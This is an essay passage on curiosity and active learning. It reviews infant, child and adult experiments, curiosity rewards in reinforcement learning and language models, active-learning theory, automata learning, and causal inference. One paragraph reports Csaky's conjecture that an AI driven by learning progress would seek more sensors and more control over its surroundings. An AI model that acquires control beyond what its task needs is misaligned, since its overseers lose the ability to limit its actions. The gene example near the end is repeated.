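This pattern rules out a simple preference for the largest error, but preferring medium surprise isn't the same as seeking progress. A toy that appears at random half the time carries about one bit of information on each opening, close to the level the infants liked best, even though all they can learn is that it's random. A preference for medium surprise therefore does little to keep a learner away from some kinds of noise. Kidd and colleagues also leave open whether the preference helps infants learn.

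*Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015) tested learning directly in 110 infants aged 11 months. Some watched a toy roll down a ramp and behind a screen, toward a wall that should have stopped it. When the experimenter removed the screen, the toy was either resting against the wall or on the far side, as if it had passed through. Others saw a toy go behind one screen and turn up behind another. Every infant had ten seconds to look at the outcome. The experimenter then moved the toy up and down while a hidden speaker played a sound, such as a squeak. Later, the experimenter tested whether the infant looked toward that toy when the sound played again.

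Infants learned which toy made a sound if the toy had just done something impossible, but showed no sign of learning if it had behaved normally. Two further groups helped rule out other explanations. Infants didn't look at the surprising toy when they heard a new sound, so they weren't just staring at it whenever they heard something. When the experimenter brought out a different toy after the impossible event, infants didn't learn its sound, which counts against general excitement as the cause of the learning.

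In the last experiment, infants had a minute to play with the toy they had seen and a new one. After an impossible event, they preferred the toy involved in it. Infants who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, and infants who had seen it hover in mid-air tended to drop it, as if the first group were checking whether it was solid and the second whether it would fall. Each group had only ten infants, and the dropping result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the findings on banging and dropping need larger samples. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a similar preference that Sim and Xu found in 13-month-olds, who spent longer reaching into a box after someone had drawn an improbable handful of balls from it.

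The infants learned the sounds better when the lesson followed a failure of their own expectations, which supports P1. The result doesn't support P2, though, because the experimenter chose both the lesson and its timing.

### Children who test their toys

By the age of four, children can do something closer to designing an experiment. Schulz and Bonawitz (2007), in *Serious fun*, gave 64 preschoolers a box with two levers, which made a duck and a straw puppet pop up. For some of the children, the experimenter and the child always pressed their levers at the same time, so the child couldn't tell which lever did what. The other children also saw the levers work separately. Then the experimenter brought out a new box and left each child alone with both boxes for a minute.

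Children usually prefer a new toy, and most of those who knew how the old box's levers worked reached for the new one first. Children who had seen only the ambiguous evidence spent longer with the old box, and 12 of those 16 pressed each lever on its own at some point, which was enough to learn what each one did. But a child pressing levers at random would eventually do this too.

Cook and colleagues designed their study to rule out that possibility. They showed preschoolers a machine that lit up and played music when certain beads touched it. Some children saw all four training beads work, while others saw only two work. Each child then received two new pairs of beads, one that could be snapped apart and one that was glued together, and saw that both pairs set off the machine.

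The rule of expected information gain predicts a difference between the groups. Suppose a child thinks that each bead has an even chance of working. Once a pair has set off the machine, three equally likely possibilities remain: only the first bead works, only the second does, or both do. Testing one bead alone should then reduce her uncertainty by 0.92 bits. If she thinks that 95% of beads work, the same test should reduce it by only 0.28 bits. Putting the pair back on the machine should not reduce her uncertainty in either case.

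Of the 40 children who had seen half the beads work, 19 pulled the pair apart and tried both beads separately, compared with one of the 20 who had seen every bead work. The two groups otherwise played in much the same way, so the uncertain children weren't just trying more things.

In a second experiment the children had only the glued pair. Nine of 20 uncertain children turned it on end so that one bead touched the machine at a time, compared with one of 20 in the other group. Nobody had shown them this, and the researchers hadn't thought of it until children did it in a pilot study. Curiosity led many children to the informative test, but more than half of the uncertain children in each experiment never ran it, even with very few things to vary.

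### Adults choosing what to practise

None of these experiments lasted long enough for a child to notice how fast she was improving. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 adults an online game in which they guessed what four families of monsters liked to eat. Three families' tastes followed rules, each harder than the last, and the fourth family's tastes were random. After 15 practice guesses with each family, people made 250 more guesses, choosing a family each time.

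The researchers told half the participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. In this group, 88 of 196 people mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of 186 in the group without the instruction. But the instructed group also spent 37% of its guesses on the random family, compared with 25% for an even split. Many of them were making the same mistake as the error-seeker, choosing the family they got wrong most often even though they could not learn it.

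The researchers then modelled each person's choices by scoring every family as a weighted sum of the person's recent success rate and the change in that rate over the last 15 guesses, with weights fitted to each person. For about seven in ten people, a model with both measures predicted choices better than a model with either alone. Among people whose choices mostly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mostly sought out low success rates.

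That is a large difference, but nobody assigned people to these strategies, and people who learn quickly have more progress to follow. The average weight on progress was also barely above zero and varied widely, so many participants must have ignored progress or even avoided it. One reason may be that progress is hard to detect. Someone guessing at random will often do better in the second half of 15 guesses than in the first, and luck alone gives the difference between the two success rates a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. To participants, practice would often have seemed to help with the random family.

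Younger children show a similar tendency. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 four-year-olds guess where cartoon characters were hiding. The children favoured characters that were new to them or on which they were improving faster, and children who were more interested in progress tended to learn better.

Researchers are still discussing the formula. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a learner should respond to the size of a change in performance, whether performance improves or worsens. If the monsters' tastes suddenly changed, a player's errors would jump. Under the ordinary formula, she would go elsewhere just when there was something new to learn, while under the alternative she would stay. The drawback is that bad luck, like good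 luck, would then look like progress, so she would need longer records to tell a real change from chance.

### How much choosing helps

Researchers use yoked controls, like those in the kitten experiments, to test whether choosing improves learning. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, had adults learn to sort shapes into two categories. One group chose which shapes to learn about, another received shapes at random, and a third saw exactly what someone in the first group had chosen.

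They expected choosing to help because people pick examples that test their current guess. If you suspected that size separates the categories, you would ask about medium-sized shapes, where the boundary must lie. A yoked partner who suspects that the angle of a line matters would see the same shapes and learn much less from them. Only the chooser's data have the fit that P1 describes.

Choosing their own examples helped people learn categories that depended on one feature. When people had to combine two features, the advantage largely disappeared, presumably because they were testing simple rules that were wrong. Data chosen to test a hypothesis are useful only if the hypothesis is roughly the right kind. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage of choosing examples.

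For children, the memory benefit of choosing what to study seems to grow with age. In *Memory enhancements from active control of learning emerge across development*, Ruggeri, Markant and colleagues asked children to memorise pictures hidden in a grid. In some rounds the children decided which picture to uncover and for how long, and in others they watched a sequence that an earlier child had chosen. In the first experiment, 51 children aged five to eight later recognised 70% of the pictures they had uncovered themselves and 67% of the others. In the second, 48 children aged four to ten recognised 71% and 61%. The youngest gained little or nothing. Among the older half of the second group, the gap was 16 percentage points, and most of it remained about a week later.

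These children probably didn't do better by filling gaps in their knowledge. They uncovered nearly every picture, so their choices mainly affected order and timing. In the second experiment, some pictures stayed in view longer at the start, and the children didn't concentrate on the ones they had seen least. A simpler explanation is that each picture appeared when the child was ready to look at it. Feeling in charge may also help. *Developmental Diversity in the Effects of Control on Memory* reports that perceived control improved children's delayed memory, but not their immediate memory, from about age seven or eight.

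A stricter test of P2 compares learners who choose for themselves with learners guided by a good curator, as Richard Atkinson did in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (1972). Students learned German words in a random order, in an order they chose themselves, or in an order set by a computer that tracked each student's answers and estimated which words would benefit most from more study. On a test a week later, students who had chosen for themselves remembered 53% more than those who had studied in random order, and students taught with the better of two computer methods remembered 108% more than the random-order group.

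This is strong evidence against P2 for this kind of learning. The students had access to their own minds, but the computer kept better records and used a better theory of forgetting. However, vocabulary suits a curator unusually well, because the items are separate and somebody already knows all the answers.

### Teaching and listening

In *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (2004), David Klahr and Milena Nigam tested whether children learn more by discovering things or by being taught. The children, aged about eight to ten, had to learn that a fair experiment changes one thing at a time. They worked with balls and ramps, and could change the type of ball and the ramp's steepness, length and surface. Some designed their own experiments without guidance, while others watched the experimenter set up good and bad comparisons and explain the difference. Afterwards,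 77% of the taught children could design fair experiments, compared with 23% of those who worked without guidance. A week later, the children who had mastered the idea were equally good at judging other pupils' science posters, however they had learned it.

This can be reconciled with the bead experiments, which used a simpler task. A four-year-old with two beads has one obvious thing to isolate, but the children using ramps had four variables to consider and nothing to show them when an experiment was badly designed. Cook and colleagues themselves expect that applying the principle to more complex problems takes formal teaching.

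The advantage of teaching over discovery may also depend on time. In *Direct Instruction vs. Discovery*, David Dean and Deanna Kuhn (2007) followed children for several months. Children who kept working on similar problems without a lesson learned more slowly but eventually did well, while the benefit of a lesson without practice tended to wear off.

Louis Alfieri and colleagues pooled 164 studies in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (2011). Explicit teaching beat unassisted discovery by 0.38 standard deviations, but discovery with help, such as feedback, worked examples or prompts to explain one's reasoning, beat other kinds of instruction by 0.30. Children seem to do best when they choose some of what they do and someone who knows the subject limits the options and corrects their mistakes. However, teaching also narrows the range of ideas a child considers, which matters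 if the teacher has missed something.

Some important learning involves hardly any choice. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996) played eight-month-olds two minutes of made-up speech with no pauses between the words. Inside a word, each syllable always led to the same next syllable, but any of three syllables could follow the end of a word. The infants could later tell the words from sequences that crossed a word boundary. Jessica Maye and colleagues (2002) showed that infants also learn categories of speech sound from how often they hear each variant. In both studies, the researchers fixed the recording in advance.

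These infants were mostly passive learners, but infants don't always learn from recordings. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) found that nine-month-old American infants learned to distinguish two Mandarin consonants from 12 sessions with live speakers, but not from video or audio recordings of the same speakers. A live speaker responds to a baby and follows her gaze, which may have helped the infants learn, or they may have found a person more interesting than a recording.

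### Curious machines

Computer scientists needed explicit formulas for curiosity long before psychologists tested whether people follow them. In some reinforcement-learning tasks, rewards are so rare that a program may never find one by chance. One remedy is for the program to give itself extra reward when it encounters something worth learning.

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that earned reward when its predictions failed. Such a program would be drawn to noise, so in another paper that year he proposed rewarding improvement in its predictions instead. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested a version of this idea on a Sony robot dog in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). They put the robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could bite or bat. It divided its experiences into groups, tracked how fast its predictions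 were improving in each and favoured the group with the most progress. Over several hours it moved from mostly random movements to simpler activities and then to actions that suited the objects, in an order nobody had set.

Many later programs nevertheless went back to prediction error, which is easier to compute with large neural networks. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the program an action that changed the channel at random. The next picture, like a coin toss, was always hard to predict, so the program was rewarded for changing channels and learned to reach the goal much more slowly. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

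Later in 2018, Burda and other colleagues published a way to reduce the problem in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They took a neural network *f* with random, permanently fixed parameters, which turns any screen *s* into a list of numbers. A second network *g* learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the program visits. The curiosity reward is the second network's error:

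r(s) = ‖ g(s) − f(s) ‖²

The error is small for familiar screens, which *g* has been trained on, and usually large for new ones. It no longer matters whether the program can predict which screen comes next, because *f* always gives the same answer for the same screen. A television with a few channels therefore becomes boring. One showing endless fresh static might not, because the method measures novelty rather than learning progress.

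The researchers tested the new reward on Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game in which the player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing program scored zero. A program trained with the new reward averaged about 8,000 points, against about 4,750 for a typical human player, and one run visited all 24 rooms of the first level. The program also tended to linger near dangerous objects, probably because surviving close to them produced unusual screens.

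The program needed curiosity to succeed there only because it had no other guidance. A few months earlier, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen at OpenAI had trained a program on the same game using one recording of a human player. They started the program near the end of the recording and moved the starting point earlier each time it could match the human's score from there. It eventually scored 74,500. This program still learned by playing, but the recording guided what it practiced, so it didn't have to search for something worth learning.

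### Curiosity rewards since 2025

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to language models. When a model practises problems with checkable answers, it often settles on one style of solution and stops trying alternatives. In *CDE*, Runpeng Dai and colleagues (2025) added a reward for answers to which the model had given a low probability, and another for when several estimates of how well it was doing disagreed. This raised scores by about three percentage points on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The gain was modest, and curiosity only varied how the model attempted problems that the engineers had chosen.

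In *MAGELLAN*, Loris Gaven, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) let a language model choose its goals in a text-based world. There were thousands of goals, such as growing a plant or raising an animal, and many were impossible. Measuring progress on each one separately would have taken too long, so the model learned to predict its progress from a goal's description. Improvement on one goal could then raise its estimate for similar ones. Of the methods compared, only this one mastered all the achievable goals as the set changed. This is good evidence that learning progress can guide what a learner practises when there are too many goals to test one by one. However, the world was small and artificial, and the comparison was with other automatic methods.

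Cansu Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) argue in *SENSEI* that general rules such as seeking information gain often lead a robot to uninteresting discoveries, like the many ways its arm can bump into a table. They asked a model trained on images and text which of two scenes looked more interesting, turned its answers into a reward, and combined this with a reward for uncertainty. In simulation, the robot arm then spent more time on meaningful actions, such as opening drawers. The model was trained largely on data that humans had produced, so the robot did not choose its experiences entirely on its own.

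Other researchers have larger ambitions for curiosity. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes building AI systems whose central drive is learning progress, subject to costs for sensing, acting, computing and remembering. In simplified form, the proposed reward is

r = L(θ_old; D) − L(θ_new; D)

where *L* is the prediction error on a stretch of observations *D*, and θ_old and θ_new are the system's parameters before and after an update. Comparing both versions on the same observations deals with a problem that Ten's participants faced, since lucky or unlucky data affect both errors alike. Csaky conjectures that such a system would also seek better sensors and more control over its surroundings whenever these would help it learn. If that is right, a drive to learn could bring other goals with it, but the proposal is a research programme and doesn't yet have results behind it.

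### Who has to do the choosing?

Some of the recent work shows that curiosity helps when rewards are rare or when there are too many possible goals for anyone to sort through, but none of it shows that a system needs curiosity to become highly capable.

A more basic reason to doubt that the learner must do the choosing is that anyone with access to a record of its errors can calculate its learning progress. Ten and colleagues point out that programs based on learning progress already choose exercises for students and training tasks for other programs. P1 holds for the learners in these systems, since the data they receive next depend on what they have and haven't learned, but P2 doesn't, since they don't select the data themselves.

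A human teacher can rarely do this well for thirty pupils at once, because she can't see most of their mistakes. That is one reason curiosity is so valuable to a child. But engineers can record a model's error on every example, so they could apply any of the three rules from outside the model, or have a second model apply them.

P2 is more plausible where nobody knows what there is to learn. Atkinson's computer had a complete list of German words, but a scientist in a new field has no such list, and outsiders can't easily judge which of her failures are worth pursuing. A curator might still measure her progress on problems she has already tried, but it would struggle to suggest the next one unless it understood the field about as well as she did. Some language models now write their own training tasks, which is one response to this difficulty, though a separate model could also write them.

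This evidence suggests that curiosity is one way for a learner to get data that suits it, and an especially good way when no competent curator is available. Advanced capability might still depend on curiosity in practice if curators can't keep up with a learner working on questions nobody has answered. The experiments on children and students can't settle this, because in nearly all of them somebody already knew the answers.

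## How many examples a learner saves by choosing them

Even when nobody knows the correct answers in advance, learning theorists can calculate how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy if the examples arrive at random, and how many it needs if it chooses them. Depending on the problem, choosing can reduce the number needed from thousands to ten or save almost nothing.

### Finding a cut-off on a line

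Suppose a drug works only above some unknown dose *w*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing a dose gives the learner a label, which is positive if the dose is high enough to work and negative if it is too low. The learner wants to find *w* to within 0.001.

A passive learner receives labelled doses drawn at random from the whole line. Say it takes the lowest positive dose it has seen as its estimate. The estimate is wrong by more than ε only if no example fell in the stretch of length ε just above *w*. One random example misses that stretch with probability 1 − ε, so *n* examples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of success, the learner needs

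(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≈ 3/ε

With ε = 0.001, that comes to 2,995 examples.

A learner that can choose its examples starts by testing 0.5. If the result is positive, the cut-off is in the lower half, so the learner tests 0.25 next. Each answer halves the interval that could contain *w*. After ten answers the interval is 1/1,024 long, so the learner has found the cut-off to within 0.001 with certainty, rather than with 95% confidence. If both learners guess the middle of the remaining gap, the one that can't choose needs about 1,500 examples and the one that can needs nine.

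The difference grows with the accuracy required. For one more decimal place, the passive learner needs about 30,000 examples and the choosing learner needs 14. The number of examples needed to reach error ε grows like 1/ε for the passive learner and log(1/ε) for the choosing learner, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes as an exponential speed-up. Similar savings are possible in some problems with many dimensions. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) discusses points spread evenly over a sphere in *d* dimensions, which a flat cut through the centre divides into positive and negative. A learner needs about d/ε labels if the examples are random and about d log(d/ε) if it chooses them.

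Choosing examples reduces the number of labels a learner needs, but not necessarily the number of examples. In Dasgupta's version of the line problem, the learner can test only the doses in a sample, which must contain about as many unlabelled points as a passive learner would need. It sorts these points and searches among them, requesting labels as it goes. If the sample had 3,000 points, it would need only about 12 labels. This helps a hospital that has plenty of scans but few radiologists to label them. It helps less when every example comes with its label, as in predicting the next word of a text, because choosing can then save only the time spent processing examples.

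### Where the saving disappears

Now suppose the drug works only within a range of doses about 0.001 wide, which could be anywhere on the line. If the learner divides the line into 1,000 slots, a negative answer rules out only the slot tested, so the learner can't halve the remaining possibilities with each test. To have an even chance of finding the range, it must test about 500 slots. Random testing would take about 690 examples, because it sometimes tests the same slot twice. Dasgupta proved that any method of choosing examples needs on the order of 1/ε of them here.

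A wider range is much easier to find. If it covers a tenth of the line, about ten random tests should hit it, and the learner can then run one halving search for each end, for a total of about 30 labels. The number of labels needed therefore depends on the width of the range, which is part of what the learner is trying to find out. It also depends heavily on luck, because a single positive example would make the narrow case easy.

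Maria-Florina Balcan, Steve Hanneke and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan nevertheless proved in 2010 that a learner that chooses its examples always needs fewer in the long run if the labels contain no errors. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) calls this result a breakthrough. The two findings are compatible because finding a range of a given width takes a fixed number of tests, however accurately the learner must then locate its ends. At high enough accuracy, the tests saved by using halving searches to locate the ends make up for those spent finding the range. If there is no such range, a learner that guesses "negative everywhere" is right from the start. But after 500 negative answers, it can't tell whether the range is absent or merely narrow, so it doesn't know whether to stop. *Activized Learning* (2011) notes that for many problems,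 choosing examples doesn't improve the guaranteed worst-case number of tests.

Hanneke had introduced a number in 2007, the disagreement coefficient, that helps predict which problems are easy. Let *h\** be the correct rule, and let B(h\*, r) be all the candidate rules that differ from it on at most a fraction *r* of the data. DIS is the set of points on which at least two of these rules disagree, and P is the share of the data that falls there. The coefficient is

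θ = the largest value, over all r > ε, of P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r

For the simple cut-off, the rules within *r* of the truth are cut-offs up to *r* away on either side. They disagree only in a stretch of length 2*r*, so θ is 2. If the truth is "negative everywhere", every range of length *r* is within *r* of the truth, wherever it lies. Together, these ranges cover the whole line, so P is 1 and θ reaches 1/ε, or 1,000 in the example. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) explains that if the good rules disagree on only a small part of the data, the learner can keep narrowing its questions to that part.

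If the labels contain no errors, a learner that asks only about points on which the remaining rules disagree needs roughly θ · d · log(1/ε) labels, where *d* measures how flexible the set of rules is. A small θ therefore guarantees a large saving. A large θ doesn't rule one out, because *Activized Learning* points out that cleverer methods of choosing sometimes need fewer labels than θ predicts.

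Errors in the labels can also remove the exponential saving. Write ν for the error rate of the best available rule, and suppose it is 5%. If the errors are scattered evenly, the learner can ask several times around each point and go with the majority. The damage is greater if they are concentrated near the cut-off, which is where a halving search asks most of its questions. Suppose that the labels in a stretch of about that size are almost coin tosses, leaning toward the right answer by only about ε/ν, or two percentage points. Detecting so slight a lean takes on the order of

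ν²/ε² = (0.05/0.001)² = 2,500 labels

A passive learner needs more, around ν/ε² = 50,000, because most of its random examples fall elsewhere. This agrees with *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), which finds that in the worst case a learner must request labels for a fraction ν of the examples it looks through. Choosing examples still reduces the number needed by a factor of about 1/ν, or 20, but that factor no longer grows as the learner aims for greater accuracy.

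In some problems, the saving depends instead on the number of features. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that must pick the best action in each situation, like a doctor choosing treatments for patients who differ in *d* measured ways. In a case designed to be hard for a passive learner, choosing which situations to experiment in reduces the theoretical measure of data needed to at most 8/*d* of the passive figure. That is at most a tenth with 80 features, but the bound guarantees no saving with eight.

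### When choosing makes learning feasible

A passive learner eventually solves all these problems. Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) describes a problem that a learner may be able to solve in a reasonable time only if it chooses its examples. The learner has to work out the design of a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of internal states, and then accepts or rejects the string.

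Angluin's learner can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string. It can also propose a complete design, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a string on which it fails. Suppose the machine accepts strings with an even number of 1s. The learner asks about the empty string (accepted) and "1" (rejected), so these must leave the machine in different states. It then asks about "0", "10" and "11". The answers fit a two-state machine in which a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. The learner proposes this machine, which is correct. With a larger machine, the first proposal is usually wrong, but each counterexample reveals at least one state the learner missed. A machine with *n* states therefore takes at most *n* proposals, and the number of questions grows only like m·n², where *m* is the length of the longest counterexample.

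Angluin showed that the learner can check a proposal against random examples instead of asking the teacher, and if the proposal passes enough of them, it is probably close to right. But the learner can't rely on its own questions alone. Suppose the machine is a combination lock that accepts only one string of 40 zeros and ones. It has just 42 states, but there are about a trillion strings to try, and each rejection rules out only one. This is the same problem as the narrow range of doses. Random examples help because they show the learner which kinds of string it will have to judge. If the lock's combination never turns up among them, missing it will cause almost no errors.

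Random examples alone don't seem to be enough to learn every automaton quickly. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989), Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that a fast method of doing so would break encryption schemes including RSA, which protects much of the internet. RSA's encryption key is public and its decryption key is secret, so anyone can encrypt random messages to produce an unlimited supply of coded messages, each labelled with a piece of the original. An automaton of moderate size with the secret key built in could compute those labels from suitably formatted coded messages. A method that learned any such automaton from examples would therefore learn to decrypt without the key. A codebreaker can't use Angluin's method, because only someone with the key could answer its questions.

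A number of random examples roughly proportional to n log n contains enough information to identify a good approximation to an *n*-state machine, but nobody knows a fast way to compute that approximation from them. The computation becomes easy when the learner chooses its own questions.

This conclusion depends on certain problems being hard for ordinary computers, in particular factoring (splitting a large number into its prime factors). Kearns and Valiant assume only that no method can factor an *n*-bit number in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of *n*. In October 2026, *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^{o(1)}* (Rousseau, 2026) gave a computer-checked proof that a method using no random choices can do it in at most C_k · 2^(n/k) steps, for any whole number *k*, where C_k is a constant that depends on *k*. This bound grows more slowly than any exponential and is far better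 than the earlier proven limit for such methods, but it doesn't contradict the assumption.

Anthropic's AI then found a fast quantum algorithm for problems about structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which some newer encryption relies. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and would be impractical even with one. The attack also addresses a different problem from factoring. In early December, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, without saying which. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies' guidance still accepted a larger version of RSA as a stopgap. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could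 with enough computing power.

No one had publicly disproved the assumption, though confidence in it was lower than a year earlier. If it is false, this proof that automata are hard to learn from random examples fails, but that doesn't provide a way to learn them. The proof could also work with a different encryption scheme in place of RSA, as long as decrypting is a simple enough calculation. One candidate is encryption based on unstructured lattices, which Aaronson says apparently remains secure.

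### A teacher needs only two examples

In some of these problems, learners that choose their examples do far better than passive learners. This is good evidence for P1, the premise that a learner needs data fitted to what it doesn't yet know. But the same mathematics is evidence against P2, the premise that only the learner can fit the data in this way.

A teacher who knows the cut-off dose can show the learner one negative example below it and one positive example above it, less than 0.001 apart. The learner then knows the cut-off as accurately as if it had asked ten questions. In *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995), Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns defined the teaching dimension of a set of rules as the number of examples a teacher needs to distinguish the hardest rule in the set from all the others. The teaching dimension is two for a cut-off on a line of separate points.

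A teacher never needs more examples than a learner that identifies the rule by asking about examples. By the time the learner is sure of the rule, the labeled examples must have ruled out every other one. A teacher could show the same labeled examples to a second learner, who could draw the same conclusion without asking anything. This second learner is a yoked control, like the adults in Markant and Gureckis's experiment who did not choose their examples. Those adults were at a disadvantage, but an ideal learner, which keeps track of every rule still consistent with the data, would not be.

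Teaching can help with automata too. In 1992, José Oncina and Pedro García described an algorithm that quickly learns an automaton from a fixed set of labelled strings, provided the set includes certain informative ones. The number of strings required grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton. So if someone prepares the data well, a passive learner can succeed even on the problem where choosing examples seems to help most.

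A teacher can pick the two decisive examples only if they already know the answer, and at the frontier of knowledge nobody does. This is a problem for the claim that two examples are enough, but it doesn't show that the learner has to choose. A curator who doesn't know the cut-off can run the halving search, choosing each dose after seeing the previous result, and then give the learner the ten labelled doses.

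| How the examples are chosen | What the chooser knows | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Nothing | 2,995 for 95% confidence |
| At equal distances, all fixed in advance | Nothing | 999 |
| One at a time, by the learner or a curator | The results so far | 10 |
| By a teacher | The cut-off | 2 |

Most of the saving comes from using earlier results to choose the next question. The person or program choosing must know which possibilities remain open. On a line, a pair of numbers is enough to record them. In a new science, they are much harder to record, so P2 is more plausible there. Even then, a second system as able as the learner could do the choosing, though someone would have to build and run it.

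Knowing the learner's state also matters because the two-example lesson works only if the learner already assumes a single cut-off. A learner that also considered ranges of doses could not rule out a second change elsewhere on the line. Real students and neural networks make assumptions that a teacher can only partly see, so a lesson that would be perfect for an ideal learner may fail for them.

### Selection in deep learning

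In the theory, the learner keeps a list of possible rules and removes those that don't fit the examples. A large neural network doesn't learn this way, and it can fit so many different rules that almost any new example might be informative. In a typical experiment, researchers give a program a large pool of unlabelled images and limit how many labels it can request. The program learns from a few labelled images, requests labels for the unlabelled images it is least sure about, trains again and repeats. The researchers compare it with a program that receives labels for random images.

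The gains from choosing examples have mostly been small. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) found that choosing which examples to label improved results by only 1–4% over random choice when labels were scarce. Two other methods improved results by up to 60% with randomly chosen labels: data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the labelled examples, such as mirror images, and semi-supervised learning, which also trains on the unlabelled examples. Choosing examples still improved results further when combined with both, so Werner and colleagues recommend it as the last step in getting the most from a dataset.

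These remedies probably work so well because a network can learn a lot about what images look like from unlabelled ones, and then needs fewer labels of any kind. The network's uncertainty may also be a poor guide to which images to label early on, when it has learned little. And the network can be uncertain about an image because the image is blurred or mislabelled, in which case another label won't help much.

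Choosing examples may also affect only how fast a learner improves. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) tested a system that looks for faulty products while a person corrects its mistakes. Choosing which items the person reviewed made no significant difference to final accuracy in any of 15 product categories. With metal nuts, choosing let the system reach its best performance in four rounds instead of nine. The person had time to correct nearly all the mistakes in either order, so the two versions ended up with much the same information. In an earlier test from a single random starting point, the passive method had seemed better in most categories, but that advantage disappeared with more starting points.

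Results have been more impressive when engineers select from already labelled data to save computation. A network's error normally falls along a power law as its dataset grows, so each further improvement takes much more data than the last. In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed in a simplified mathematical model that removing the least useful examples could make the error fall exponentially instead. They also beat the usual power law in experiments on image recognition. It was best to keep hard examples when data were plentiful and easy ones when data were scarce. But most existing ways of scoring examples worked poorly on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and the best ones needed a lot of computation and a label for every image.

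Sören Mindermann and colleagues introduced a method called RHO-LOSS in the same year, in *Prioritized Training on Points That Are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*. It deals with the weakness of the error-seeking learner, which keeps returning to noise. Before training begins, a small reference model learns from separate data. During training, each candidate example gets the score

score = (current model's error) − (reference model's error)

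The method gives a high score to an example on which the reference model has a small error and the current model still has a large one. A mislabelled photograph scores low because both models have large errors on it. A photograph the current model has already learned also scores low. On a million clothing photographs from the web, many with wrong labels, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and reached an accuracy two percentage points higher.

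In 2024, Talfan Evans and colleagues at Google DeepMind published JEST, which applies a similar score to whole batches of images and captions, because the value of one example can depend on the others in the batch. Its reference model had learned from a smaller, carefully chosen dataset. JEST matched the best earlier models with up to 13 times fewer training steps and 10 times less computation.

These figures compare particular training runs, and later tests have been less favourable. *No Train No Gain* (Jean Kaddour and colleagues, 2023) compared several supposedly efficient ways of training language models, including RHO-LOSS, with ordinary training that used the same amount of computation. The advantages of these methods disappeared when the ordinary training also reduced the size of its adjustments to zero by the end, as good practice recommends. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Junjie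 Oscar Yin and Alexander Rush, 2025) tested ways of choosing examples to adapt language models to particular tasks, and counted the computation needed to score the examples. Sophisticated methods were almost never the best use of computation, and methods that needed less of it usually did better.

RHO-LOSS and JEST choose data partly by the current model's errors, so the choice depends on the learner's progress. But engineers write the scoring rule, and the reference model provides information the learner lacks. In P2's terms, the fit between data and learner comes partly from a curator.

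A learner that selects examples can also use only those already in the pool, and Dasgupta gives an example where this matters a great deal. Most of the points lie on one circle, where the correct rule cuts off a tiny positive slice that is as hard to find as the narrow range of doses. A few points lie on a second circle, which the same rule cuts exactly in half. The learner can quickly find the two places where the rule crosses the second circle and use them to work out where to look for the slice on the first. It then needs only about log(1/ε) labels. But if one point in a million comes from the second circle, the learner may have to collect millions of unlabelled points before it has one from that circle to ask about. A learner that could create its own test points could make one on that circle immediately.

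## What can be learned about causes without experimenting

With enough random examples, a passive learner could in principle answer every question in the previous section, though the calculation might take too long. But some questions about causes cannot be answered from observations alone, however many a learner collects.

### Two genes that usually agree

Suppose a biologist records whether two genes, X and Y, are on (1) or off (0) in individual cells. Each gene is on in half the cells, and the two genes are in the same state in 90% of all cells. So both are on in 45% of cells, both are off in 45%, only X is on in 5%, and only Y is on in 5%.

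Suppose a biologist observes that two genes, X and Y, are in the same state, on or off, in 90% of cells. X may control Y, Y may control X, or a hidden gene Z may control both, with each matching Z about 95% of the time. All three explanations predict exactly the same percentages, so examining another million cells would only measure those percentages more precisely. To tell the explanations apart, the biologist has to intervene, for example by forcing X on in a new batch of cells.

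| | X controls Y | Y controls X | Z controls both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is on, among cells where X happens to be on | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Y is on, after the biologist forces X on | 90% | 50% | 50% |
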